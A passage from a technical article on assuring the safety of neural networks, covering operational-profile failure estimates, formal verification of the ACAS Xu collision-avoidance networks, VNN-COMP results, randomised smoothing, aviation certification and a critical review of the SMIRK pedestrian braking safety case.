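| Clear day | 80% | 0.1% | 0.080% |
| Clear night | 15% | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| Rain | 4% | 2% | 0.080% |
| Fog | 1% | 20% | 0.200% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.435% |

A test set with equal numbers of images from each condition would give an average error rate of 5.65%, 13 times too high for this use. Weighting also shows that improvement would help most in fog, which accounts for 1% of the driving but nearly half of the errors. If errors in fog are also more dangerous, the tester can weight them by severity too.

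Metamorphic tests can contribute to such an estimate. A developer with few photographs of real fog could add artificial fog to labelled images and count the network's wrong answers. The result would depend on how closely the artificial fog resembles real fog, so the developer should compare it with results on the real photographs.

Zhao and colleagues then combine testing with evidence from development. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a network fails once in 10,000 uses, and think that otherwise it fails once in 100. After 300 tests drawn from expected use, all without a failure, their confidence in the better rate should rise to

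(0.9 × 0.9999³⁰⁰) / (0.9 × 0.9999³⁰⁰ + 0.1 × 0.99³⁰⁰) = 99.4%

This result depends on the guess about the worse rate. If the alternative were one failure in 1,000, the same tests would raise their confidence only to 92.2%, because a network that bad would still often pass 300 tests. Zhao and colleagues use a conservative method that considers every starting belief consistent with what the engineers can justify and reports the least favourable result. This prevents a convenient assumption from making a network look safe, but the method still relies on the initial 90%, which the engineers must justify separately.

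Like the rule of three, the calculation assumes independent tests and an unchanged network. It also assumes that the operational profile stays the same, and Zhao and colleagues call changes in it a major challenge. If fog in the table rose from 1% to 10% of driving and clear days fell to 71%, the failure rate would rise from 0.435% to about 2.2% with the same network. A company that moved its cars from Phoenix to San Francisco would therefore have to recalculate the rate for the local weather, and would need many more tests in fog to do so reliably.

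## Proving properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover the inputs that tests leave out. The best-known example is the verification of an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its networks are tiny. Their inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers can write the required behavior as inequalities. Specifying the behavior of a network that finds pedestrians in camera images is much harder.

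### From a large table to 45 small networks

ACAS Xu began as a table. Its designers described an encounter by seven quantities: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. For every combination on a grid of these values, software calculated a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", which lets the aircraft keep its course, and a weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turn to the left or right.

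Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that even a thinned-out table had 120 million states and took up more than 2 GB, too much for the certified computers on aircraft. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, so they trained a network to approximate the table in 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the space.

The best and second-best advice often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can swap them. With an ordinary loss function, the network reproduced the table's turning advice only 72% to 74% of the time. Julian and colleagues then penalised errors more heavily when they could change the advice, which raised agreement to 90–94%. In simulated encounters with noisy sensors, the network did better than the table on most measures and slightly worse on one. They attribute the better results to the network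 smoothing out the jumps between the table's grid points.

To make the calculation faster, the developers later replaced the single network with 45, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until loss of vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and produces five scores. It has six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total and about 13,000 learned parameters.

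An engineer could in principle check every entry in the table. But the networks accept any distance or angle, including those between grid points, so no number of simulated encounters can cover every input.

### A property and a search for violations

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties that the networks should have and built a program to check them. In words, the third property is that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never advises "clear of conflict". The lowest score marks the best advice in these networks, so the property is

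score(clear of conflict) > lowest of the four turn scores

for every input that meets these conditions:

- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The intruder is within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly head-on.
- The aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. Each neuron in these networks is a ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The rest of the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. If the sign of every neuron's input were known, the network would reduce to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, could find a violation or rule one out. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

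Reluplex avoids trying most combinations of positive and negative neuron inputs. It treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables, which can temporarily violate the rule that the output equals max(0, input). It first uses the simplex method to bring every variable within its limits, then repairs the neurons that break this rule. A repair can push other variables out of range, so the program repeats both steps. It splits the problem only after repairing the same neuron five times, with one case for a positive input to that neuron and one for a negative input.

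The program also tightens the limits on each variable, which often determines the state of other neurons. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine the rest. If the program finds values that satisfy every constraint, they describe an input that violates the property. If every case ends in a contradiction, no such input exists and the property holds.

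| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. No "clear of conflict" for an intruder approaching head-on | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
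| 4. No "clear of conflict" for a slower intruder directly ahead, flying away | 42 | Proved for all | 3 hours |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The expected advice in one region each | 1 each | All proved | 89 hours |
| 7. No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Timed out | not reported |
| 8. After "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when vertical separation is large | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

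Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 violations in about ten days of computing, and timed out five times. The violation of property 8 was a real fault in the network, which disagreed with the table, as simulations had already suggested. The developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of property 2 arose because the property was wrong. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and Katz and colleagues report that this behavior was later judged acceptable.

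The proof of Property 3 is also limited, because it rules out absurd advice in one situation but does not show that the aircraft would avoid a collision. At a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart meet in less than a second, and a turn of three degrees a second would hardly help by then. Katz and colleagues leave proving collision avoidance to future work, which would have to combine the network with a model of how aircraft move.

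### How bounds cover infinitely many inputs

Most newer tools first calculate limits on the network's output and split into cases only if those limits are too wide. For example, a network might have one input, x, and one neuron, ReLU(2x − 1). If x is between 0.9 and 1.1, then 2x is between 1.8 and 2.2, and 2x − 1 is between 0.8 and 1.2. Both limits are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. This proves, without splitting into cases, that the output lies between 0.8 and 1.2 for every x in the range.

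Now suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. For the same range of x, each term lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so this method puts the difference between 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. These bounds are too loose because the method bounds each term separately, without accounting for both containing the same x. The property that the output stays below 0.1 is true, but these bounds can't prove it. In a deep network, the bounds get looser from layer to layer.

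Splitting the range tightens the bounds. With two equal pieces, x between 0.9 and 1.0 and x between 1.0 and 1.1, the bounds on each piece are −0.1 and 0.1. With four equal pieces they shrink to −0.05 and 0.05, which proves the property.

Keeping track of formulas is more efficient than keeping track of ranges alone. Here both neurons have positive inputs, so each outputs x, and x − x is exactly 0. If x can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the ReLU follows two different formulas, so the outputs no longer cancel this way. But over that range, the ReLU's graph lies between the lines x/2 and (x + 1)/2. The difference between the two outputs is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 0.5 and, by the same argument, at least −0.5. Splitting the range at zero shows that the difference is exactly 0, because both neurons output 0 when x is negative and x when it is positive.

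| Method, for x between −1 and 1 | Bounds on ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) |
|---|---|
| Ranges only | −1 to 1 |
| Straight lines above and below each ReLU | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Formulas, after splitting at x = 0 | exactly 0 |

Each split can double the work, so 30 undecided neurons could produce about a billion cases. A wider set of inputs usually leaves more neurons undecided, so tools can often prove a property for tiny changes to an input but not for larger ones.

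### What the tools of 2026 can prove

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run verification tools on the same networks and properties. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the July results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The best tools again combined straight-line bounds with case splitting on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved that the property held in 1,982 of them and found violations in the other 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, although two researchers had created it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

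Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, proving 139 and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per proof of property 1. Faster hardware explains some of the improvement, but much of it comes from better methods.

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the other networks.

| Network's task | Learned settings | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
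|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small photographs, vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs, 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network does not reliably predict how hard the network is to verify. The tool solved every problem for VGG-16 but left more than a third unsolved for vision transformers a thousand times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to only a single pixel, which leaves few neurons undecided. A claim that a tool can verify a network of a certain size therefore means little unless it specifies which inputs the proof covers.

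The solved percentages are also hard to interpret, because the designers of several problem sets removed images that were too easy to verify. Certified accuracy is more useful. It is the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool can prove that no change up to a given size alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues report it for networks that classify small photographs into ten categories and were trained to be easy to verify. When each colour value can change by up to 2 levels out of 255, one network has an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8 levels has an ordinary accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%. It misclassifies more than four in ten unaltered images, which is too many for a car's camera system, even with proofs for some of the others.

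### No formula for a pedestrian

ACAS Xu's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can describe every head-on encounter with a few inequalities. A camera image consists of millions of brightness values, and nobody can write inequalities that are true of exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. Without them, there is no way to formally state the most important property, that the network detects every pedestrian.

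Researchers instead take one hand-labelled image and prove that the network gives the same answer for every image close to it. The proof does not cover a different pedestrian, or the same one in fog. It also covers only changes much smaller than the stickers and fake signs that researchers have tried on production cars.

One VNN-COMP problem set uses camera movements instead of changes in brightness. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers in a third of a microsecond.

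Another set of properties uses a second network to generate the images. The generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance ahead. Each property requires the distance estimated from the picture to stay close to the one requested. The inputs are again few and meaningful, as in ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. The approach is promising, but a proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that these resemble what the car's camera records.

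### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee for networks too large for these tools. The software makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each, has the network classify them and takes the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 how far someone could alter the original image without changing that answer.

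Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the top one for a share p of all possible noisy copies. Altering the image by a distance r shifts the whole cloud of copies. In the worst case, the boundary between the classes is flat and lies directly across the direction of the shift, and the top class's share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The top class keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means that r has to be less than

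R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the guaranteed radius is about 1.16.

The distance r is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73. A radius of 1.16 therefore covers a very faint pattern spread across the whole image, but not one pixel changing from black to white, let alone a sticker.

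Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the software must estimate it from a sample. If n copies all get the same answer, the lower limit on p with 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). Raising that limit to 0.99 takes 688 copies that all agree. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which can raise the radius to about 1.9.

A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each frame. If the network took 5 milliseconds per copy, it could process six copies one after another. Even if all six agreed, the lower limit on p would be only 0.32, and a guarantee requires more than one half. Processing 688 copies would take 3.4 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres a second travels about 100 metres. Graphics processors can handle many copies at once, but they would have to average 0.05 milliseconds per copy to keep up with the camera.

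Developers can calculate the radius for test images before release, when speed doesn't matter. But the guarantee applies to the majority answer, not to the network's answer on a single clean image, so the car would still have to process several noisy copies of every frame. At 99.9% confidence, the guarantee can also be wrong for up to one frame in a thousand, or about one every 33 seconds.

### Proofs about language

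VNN-COMP comes closest to verifying a conversational system with its two sentence classifiers. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other handles medical questions. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. It does the same for generated rewordings of the sentence, and the smallest box containing all the results defines the region to check. The property is that the classifier gives the same correct answer everywhere in that box.

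α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck refuted 61% of these properties. That looks alarming, but many points in a box may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the violations could never occur. A proof has the opposite weakness, because a new rewording might fall outside the box. In both cases the result applies only to the small classifier and not to the language model that produces its inputs.

None of the competition's problem sets appears to contain a full speech recogniser or translator. Some speech failures can be specified precisely. For example, Whisper might well violate the property "if every sound in the recording is quieter than a given level, the transcript is empty". The main obstacle is proving such a property, because Whisper's largest versions have about 1.5 billion parameters and a proof would have to account for every possible choice of token. For translation, the specification is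 as hard to write as the one for pedestrians, because nobody has a formula for "means the same".

### What a proof leaves out

A proof about ACAS Xu applies to the inputs the network receives, whether or not they are accurate. If a faulty sensor reports an intruder at 5,000 feet when it is really at 1,700, the network may advise "clear of conflict" without violating property 3.

Julian and colleagues explain that the system allows for ordinary sensor error by weighting several estimates of the situation by probability and choosing the advice with the best combined score. But a property that holds for each estimate need not hold for the combination. Suppose two estimates are equally likely, one placing the intruder slightly to the right of straight ahead and the other slightly to the left. The scores below are invented, and lower is better. The weak turns, not shown, score worse than any of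 these.

| Estimate | Strong left | Clear of conflict | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder slightly to the right | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Intruder slightly to the left | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The network satisfies property 3 for both estimates because "clear of conflict" is not the best advice for either. But that advice has the best average score, so the system would choose it. To rule this out, engineers would have to verify the whole calculation rather than just the network.

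Rounding errors are another gap, because the mathematics assumes exact numbers and computers round them. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic was too slow. It checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when necessary, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result. The same network can also give slightly different outputs on two computers that add the numbers in a different order. VNN-COMP's organisers therefore accept some violations that hold only to within 0.0001, but do not penalise a tool that claims to have proved the property in those cases.

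Verification tools also have bugs. The judges marked 94 of NeuralSAT's answers as wrong or lacking a valid example, and one of α,β-CROWN's. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but it gave ten wrong answers on others. A false proof would also be hard to catch here, because the designers of this set had removed most of the images with known violations. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

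A wrong specification is harder to detect, because no tool can check whether engineers chose the right property. Property 2 was recognized as a mistake only because the networks violated it. If they had satisfied it, the proof would have seemed reassuring. A proof can therefore support one step in a safety case, but engineers still need evidence about the sensors, the software and the choice of properties.

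### Aviation certification

Regulators are interested in formal verification but have not made it a standard route to approval. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace, concluded that formal methods could help meet some certification objectives, such as showing that a model is stable and robust. It did not recommend any particular method or tool.

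VNN-COMP also includes networks from Collins that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. One type of property requires the estimate to move in the right direction when signs of wear increase. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, proving that the property held in 45 and finding violations in 17. Verification suits these networks because they are small and engineers can state what they expect.

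EASA is still developing its rules for machine learning. In March 2024 it published the second issue of its AI guidance, which covers systems that assist people or work with them (EASA, 2026). On November 10, 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety (EASA, 2026). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

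On June 3, 2026, EASA released for comment a draft third issue of the guidance, which extends it to more highly automated systems. These would probably include an unmanned aircraft that followed a network's advice without a pilot, so the rules most relevant to ACAS Xu are among the least settled.

The September paper tells regulators to ask how a developer has verified a model's robustness, but it doesn't mention formal methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives. An industry standard might fill part of this gap. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, gives June 2026 as the target date for publishing guidelines for aircraft systems that use machine learning. None of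 these documents describes a regulator approving an aircraft system based on a proof about a neural network.

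## A published safety case for a pedestrian braking system

Few developers publish a full safety case, which has to combine proofs, test results and other evidence into one argument about a whole system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. The Swedish research institute RISE built SMIRK with several engineering companies and warns against using it in a real car.

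The team also released the code, images and test results, so outsiders can check the argument. The researchers conclude that SMIRK's machine learning is safe within narrow operating conditions. Their figures support much of this, but by the same figures SMIRK seems to miss one kind of pedestrian, a road worker, more often than its own limit allows.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

When SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead, the software estimates the time until the car would hit it. If that is less than four seconds, the software checks the camera. At 70 km/h, the highest speed in SMIRK's operating conditions, a car four seconds from a stationary person is 78 metres away.

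YOLOv5s, a network with 191 layers and about 7.5 million learned settings, then searches the latest camera image and draws a box around anything it classifies as a person. A second network, the detector for unfamiliar inputs, checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images. Finally, hand-written rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. If the object passes every check, SMIRK brakes at full power.

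The checks that run after YOLOv5s can only cancel braking. They protect against "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for something like a traffic cone, but they can't detect a pedestrian that the camera network has missed.

SMIRK's simulated world is very simple. The car drives on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

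The simulator's catalogue supplied eight human figures: six adults in casual or business clothes, a boy and a male road worker. Each figure moved through the same 616 scenarios in front of a stationary car, at various speeds, angles and distances. Five basic shapes, such as cones and pyramids, represented objects that should not trigger the brakes.

The team trained the network on three of the adults and tested it during development on two others. For the final verification they used the remaining woman, the boy and the road worker. Keeping the figures separate stops the network from scoring well by memorising them, but it also means the 208,884 verification images contain only three different figures.

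### One requirement from top to bottom

The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS has six stages, which together require 34 items, such as requirements, data sets and test reports. The table shows how each stage addresses the danger of missing a pedestrian.

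| AMLAS stage | What SMIRK's safety case contains |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Hazard: SMIRK misses a pedestrian and does not brake. The system must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. |
| 2. Requirements | The camera component may miss pedestrians in at most 7% of images within 50 metres. |
| 3. Data | The images must include every type of pedestrian in the operating conditions. |
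| 4. Learning | On the developers' test images, the component misses 0.31%. |
| 5. Verification | On images that the developers had not used, it misses 3.2%. |
| 6. Deployment | In 25 simulated encounters, the complete system brakes every time. |

The measured 3.2% is less than half the limit. This figure is slightly too low because Borg and colleagues divide by all images, including some with no pedestrian. Excluding those images gives about 3.4%, which is still well below the limit.

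The 7% limit is harder to justify. The researchers adapted it from earlier research and took a related target, 93% accuracy, from a worked example in AMLAS. They did not derive either figure from the number of people a car could acceptably hit. The effect of a miss in 7% of images also depends on how the misses are distributed. SMIRK may brake a tenth of a second late if they are scattered, but if they all come from the same few encounters, it may not brake for those people at all.

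For the deployment stage, the team chose 25 encounters from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions, so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead of the car. The car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres a second before one collision, but in the other it was still travelling at almost its initial speed of 16 metres a second (58 km/h) when it hit a woman running towards it. Both tests still counted as passes because they only required SMIRK to start braking.

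SMIRK also did not brake for a basic shape in any of 26 runs. Even if these runs were independent, that result would be compatible with ghost braking in up to 11% of such encounters.

### How the detector for unfamiliar inputs works

The detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a picture and then rebuild it. SMIRK's autoencoder stretches the contents of the box around the supposed pedestrian to a standard shape and compresses them to 1,024 numbers, about a thirtieth of the original amount. It then rebuilds the picture from those numbers. It should rebuild pedestrians like those in the training images well and a pyramid badly.

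The detector measures the difference as

error = average of (original pixel − rebuilt pixel)²

and rejects the object if the error is above 0.004. For example, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a picture in which every rebuilt pixel is off by 0.05 has an error of 0.0025, so the detector accepts it. If every pixel is off by 0.08, the error is 0.0064 and the detector rejects it. The team chose the threshold so that the number of rejections in its validation images roughly matched the number of known odd objects.

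The table shows how the detector changed the results on the verification images.

| Error | Limit | Camera network alone | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

Without the detector, SMIRK would exceed its limit for false alarms. The detector removed 307 false alarms within 80 metres but added 2,762 misses, about nine for every false alarm removed.

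Borg and colleagues have a reason to accept more misses. The driver can still brake if SMIRK fails to, but has almost no chance of counteracting sudden full braking. This reasoning assumes that the driver is already watching the road. SMIRK has no display or sound, so it can't alert the driver when it has rejected something, as Tesla's visibility warning attempts to do. With the same reaction time and braking as in the Tesla calculation, a driver at 70 km/h needs about 74 metres to stop. That leaves four metres to spare if the driver starts to react when SMIRK should have braked.

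A wrong rejection is also permanent. SMIRK follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so it will not brake for a rejected pedestrian even if every later image is clear.

### The road worker

The road worker accounts for 92% of the misses the detector added. YOLOv5s missed him in only 54 images, but the detector then rejected him in another 2,546. The most likely reason is that his work clothes look unlike anything the three training figures wore.

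Borg and colleagues do not report the road worker's miss rate within 50 metres, but their other results allow a good estimate. All the extra misses occurred within that distance. The three verification figures moved through the same scenarios, so about a third of the 92,592 images within 50 metres, or roughly 30,900, should show the road worker. The component therefore missed him in about 8% of those images, which is above the 7% limit.

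The researchers did check the boy separately, calling children the most troublesome group, and found that SMIRK missed 0.81% within 50 metres, well within the limit. A similar check on the road worker would probably have shown a failure. The limit formally applies to all pedestrians together, but another requirement is that SMIRK must identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. Cars are also especially likely to meet road workers on the road, as Waymo's entries into closed lanes illustrate.

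More varied training images might fix this fault, but the underlying problem would be harder to fix. The detector measures how well it can rebuild a picture, not whether the picture contains a person, so any unusual-looking pedestrian could have a high error.

The detector also could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians within 10 metres, so the team switched it off at that range. An early version examined the whole image and seemed promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it barely responded to the basic shapes. The final version examines only the box, so it is less suited to detecting when the car has left its operating conditions.

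A detector also takes time to run. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) point out in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* that giving it more time can improve its accuracy but leaves less for the braking network, because both use the same computer. By designing the two together, they reduced the estimated risk of a camera-based braking system by 42.3% without using more computing resources. SMIRK's slowest result took 52 milliseconds, within its limit of 100, but it was not running on a car's computer.

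### From the simulator to the road

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not systematically analysed how their safety case would apply to a real car. They expect the requirements to carry over but think the data and deployment work would change most.

The lack of variety is probably the largest obstacle. The simulator contains only what the team's scripts add, and apart from moving clouds the scenery hardly varies. A real country road has dogs, road signs, parked tractors and long shadows, any of which the network might mistake for a person. SMIRK's false-alarm rate was measured without them, so it gives little idea of how often a real car would brake unnecessarily.

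The simulated radar is also simplified. Every pedestrian, including the boy, returns the same signal, and every basic shape returns the signal of a simple sphere. In earlier work, some of the same researchers ran very similar tests in two simulators and got considerably different results, so passing in one simulator is weak evidence that the system would work on a real road.

The case leaves out deliberate attacks such as altered signs because the standard it follows excludes them. It also covers only SMIRK, although a real car would have other assistance systems that share the same sensors and brakes.

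The companies were highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest legal responsibility, so the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what. The researchers accept that this weakens the validity of their work. The gap would be more serious in the safety case for a product, where someone must be accountable for each claim.

### Does a safety case just justify a decision already made?

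The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. A company that has spent years on a product will look for evidence that it is safe, and can nearly always find some. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls constructing a safety case "an example of motivated reasoning", in which developers try to show that a system is safe instead of asking impartially whether it is.

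The best-known example of a flawed safety case comes from aviation. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that many of the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades.

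SMIRK's safety case contains a discrepancy of the kind that critics worry about. One requirement allows SMIRK to miss a pedestrian two or more times in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the results section allows this in up to 3%. The measured figure on the verification images is 2.3%, so SMIRK passes the test in the results section but fails the requirement as written. The discrepancy may be a drafting slip, but the verification's conclusion was that SMIRK had met every requirement.

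Independent review is the obvious remedy. Engineers from Infotiv, who had not helped develop the network, led SMIRK's verification, but Infotiv was a partner in the project, and the people who inspected the requirements also came from partner organisations. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous safety cases, describes outside reviewers as a good defence against bias but notes that they are usually brought in towards the end, when changes are presumably hardest to make. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that government bodies or accredited third parties check each case and keep the approved versions in a registry.

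Another remedy is to make developers write down reasons their argument might be wrong, which safety engineers call defeaters. *Assurance 2.0* recommends including defeaters and the responses to them in the safety case, and also proposes a "countercase" that argues for the opposite conclusion. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a standard form for recording each defeater, because adding all the details to the main argument soon makes it unreadable. A card for SMIRK could have said that the detector may reject people in unfamiliar clothes, which would have prompted someone to check the road worker.

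However, the people who write the defeaters may be as biased as those who write the case. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that finding defeaters takes a lot of work and depends on analysts' judgement, so it can suffer from confirmation bias. An analyst can also fill a form with minor doubts that are easy to answer.

Evidence from use is harder to dismiss. Zhao and colleagues propose that operators first restrict where and how a system runs, then relax the restrictions as failure-free use increases their confidence. A safety case would then contain predictions that experience could contradict. This helps only if someone decides in advance which results would mean restoring the restrictions.

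These remedies reduce the problem but don't remove it. Openness may help most, because anyone can find the road worker and the mismatched limits in SMIRK's published figures. A carmaker's private safety case could have the same faults, and only the carmaker's staff and perhaps a regulator could find them.

### Estimating performance by situation

SMIRK's overall miss rate concealed a much higher rate for one figure. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to avoid this by dividing the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and keeping a separate record for each. They tested it on a newer version of YOLO and 10,000 real driving images. For each situation, they estimate the share of people that the network finds as

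(found + 1) / (found + missed + 2)

The added numbers act like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. They barely change the estimate when there is plenty of data, and they prevent a handful of observations from producing an estimate of exactly 0% or 100%.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
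| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The overall figure is almost the same as the one for clear days and does not reveal the result in fog. That result comes from only 22 people, so its standard 95% interval is wide (about 8% to 45%), but even 45% is far below 65%. Herd and colleagues treat fog at dawn or dusk mainly as a situation that needs more testing, whereas the figures already suggest a real weakness, unless most of the 22 people come from the same few images.

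The 65% isn't comparable with SMIRK's results, because the real images include distant and partly hidden people. The method also counts missing someone far away the same as missing someone in front of the car, although the first matters less.

The imaginary observations can be misleading in very small samples. The test set contained one truck in fog at night, and the network missed it, but the formula still gives an estimated detection rate of 1/3. Herd and colleagues attach a high uncertainty to this estimate, and an engineer who ignored it would be far too optimistic.

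The number of situations also grows very quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with three possible values each would produce 59,049 situations, most with little or no data. And the method can't estimate performance in a situation nobody has listed. If SMIRK's team had not thought of clothing as a condition, records for each kind of weather would not have revealed the problem with the road worker.

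### Safety evidence that falls behind the product

SMIRK's team froze its requirements before testing, but the mismatched limits show that even a small project can lose track of them. Commercial systems keep changing, and Saeeda and Abraham (2026) use the term "requirements debt" for the backlog that builds up when a system changes faster than its requirements, tests and safety evidence. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, they interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers who work on perception systems for vehicles.

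If a new camera has a different resolution or range, the software that combines camera and radar data needs recalibrating, and the old test results may no longer apply. If the team postpones this work, the written requirements gradually stop describing what the car does. Interviewees reported similar delays after teams retrained a model, changed the system's design or entered a country with different rules.

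One machine-learning engineer said the main requirement was that any regression should be "justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important". That rule is sensible if somebody checks who the regression affects. In SMIRK, the improvement was fewer false alarms, and the regression mostly affected the road worker.

The interviews are good evidence that these problems exist in the industry, but they can't show how common the problems are or whether any has caused a crash. Saeeda and Abraham recommend a register of overdue checks and a safety case that developers update whenever they retrain the model. Lee and colleagues add that companies often build on models from other suppliers, who can change them without notice, so a company's safety case might describe a model that is no longer in use.

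### Cars that take spoken or written instructions

Some newer driving models combine vision and language, so that a passenger can tell the car to overtake or turn round. The car might obey a dangerous instruction, which is a hazard that SMIRK does not have. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) outlines a safety case for one such model, SimLingo, which drives in a simulator using a single camera.

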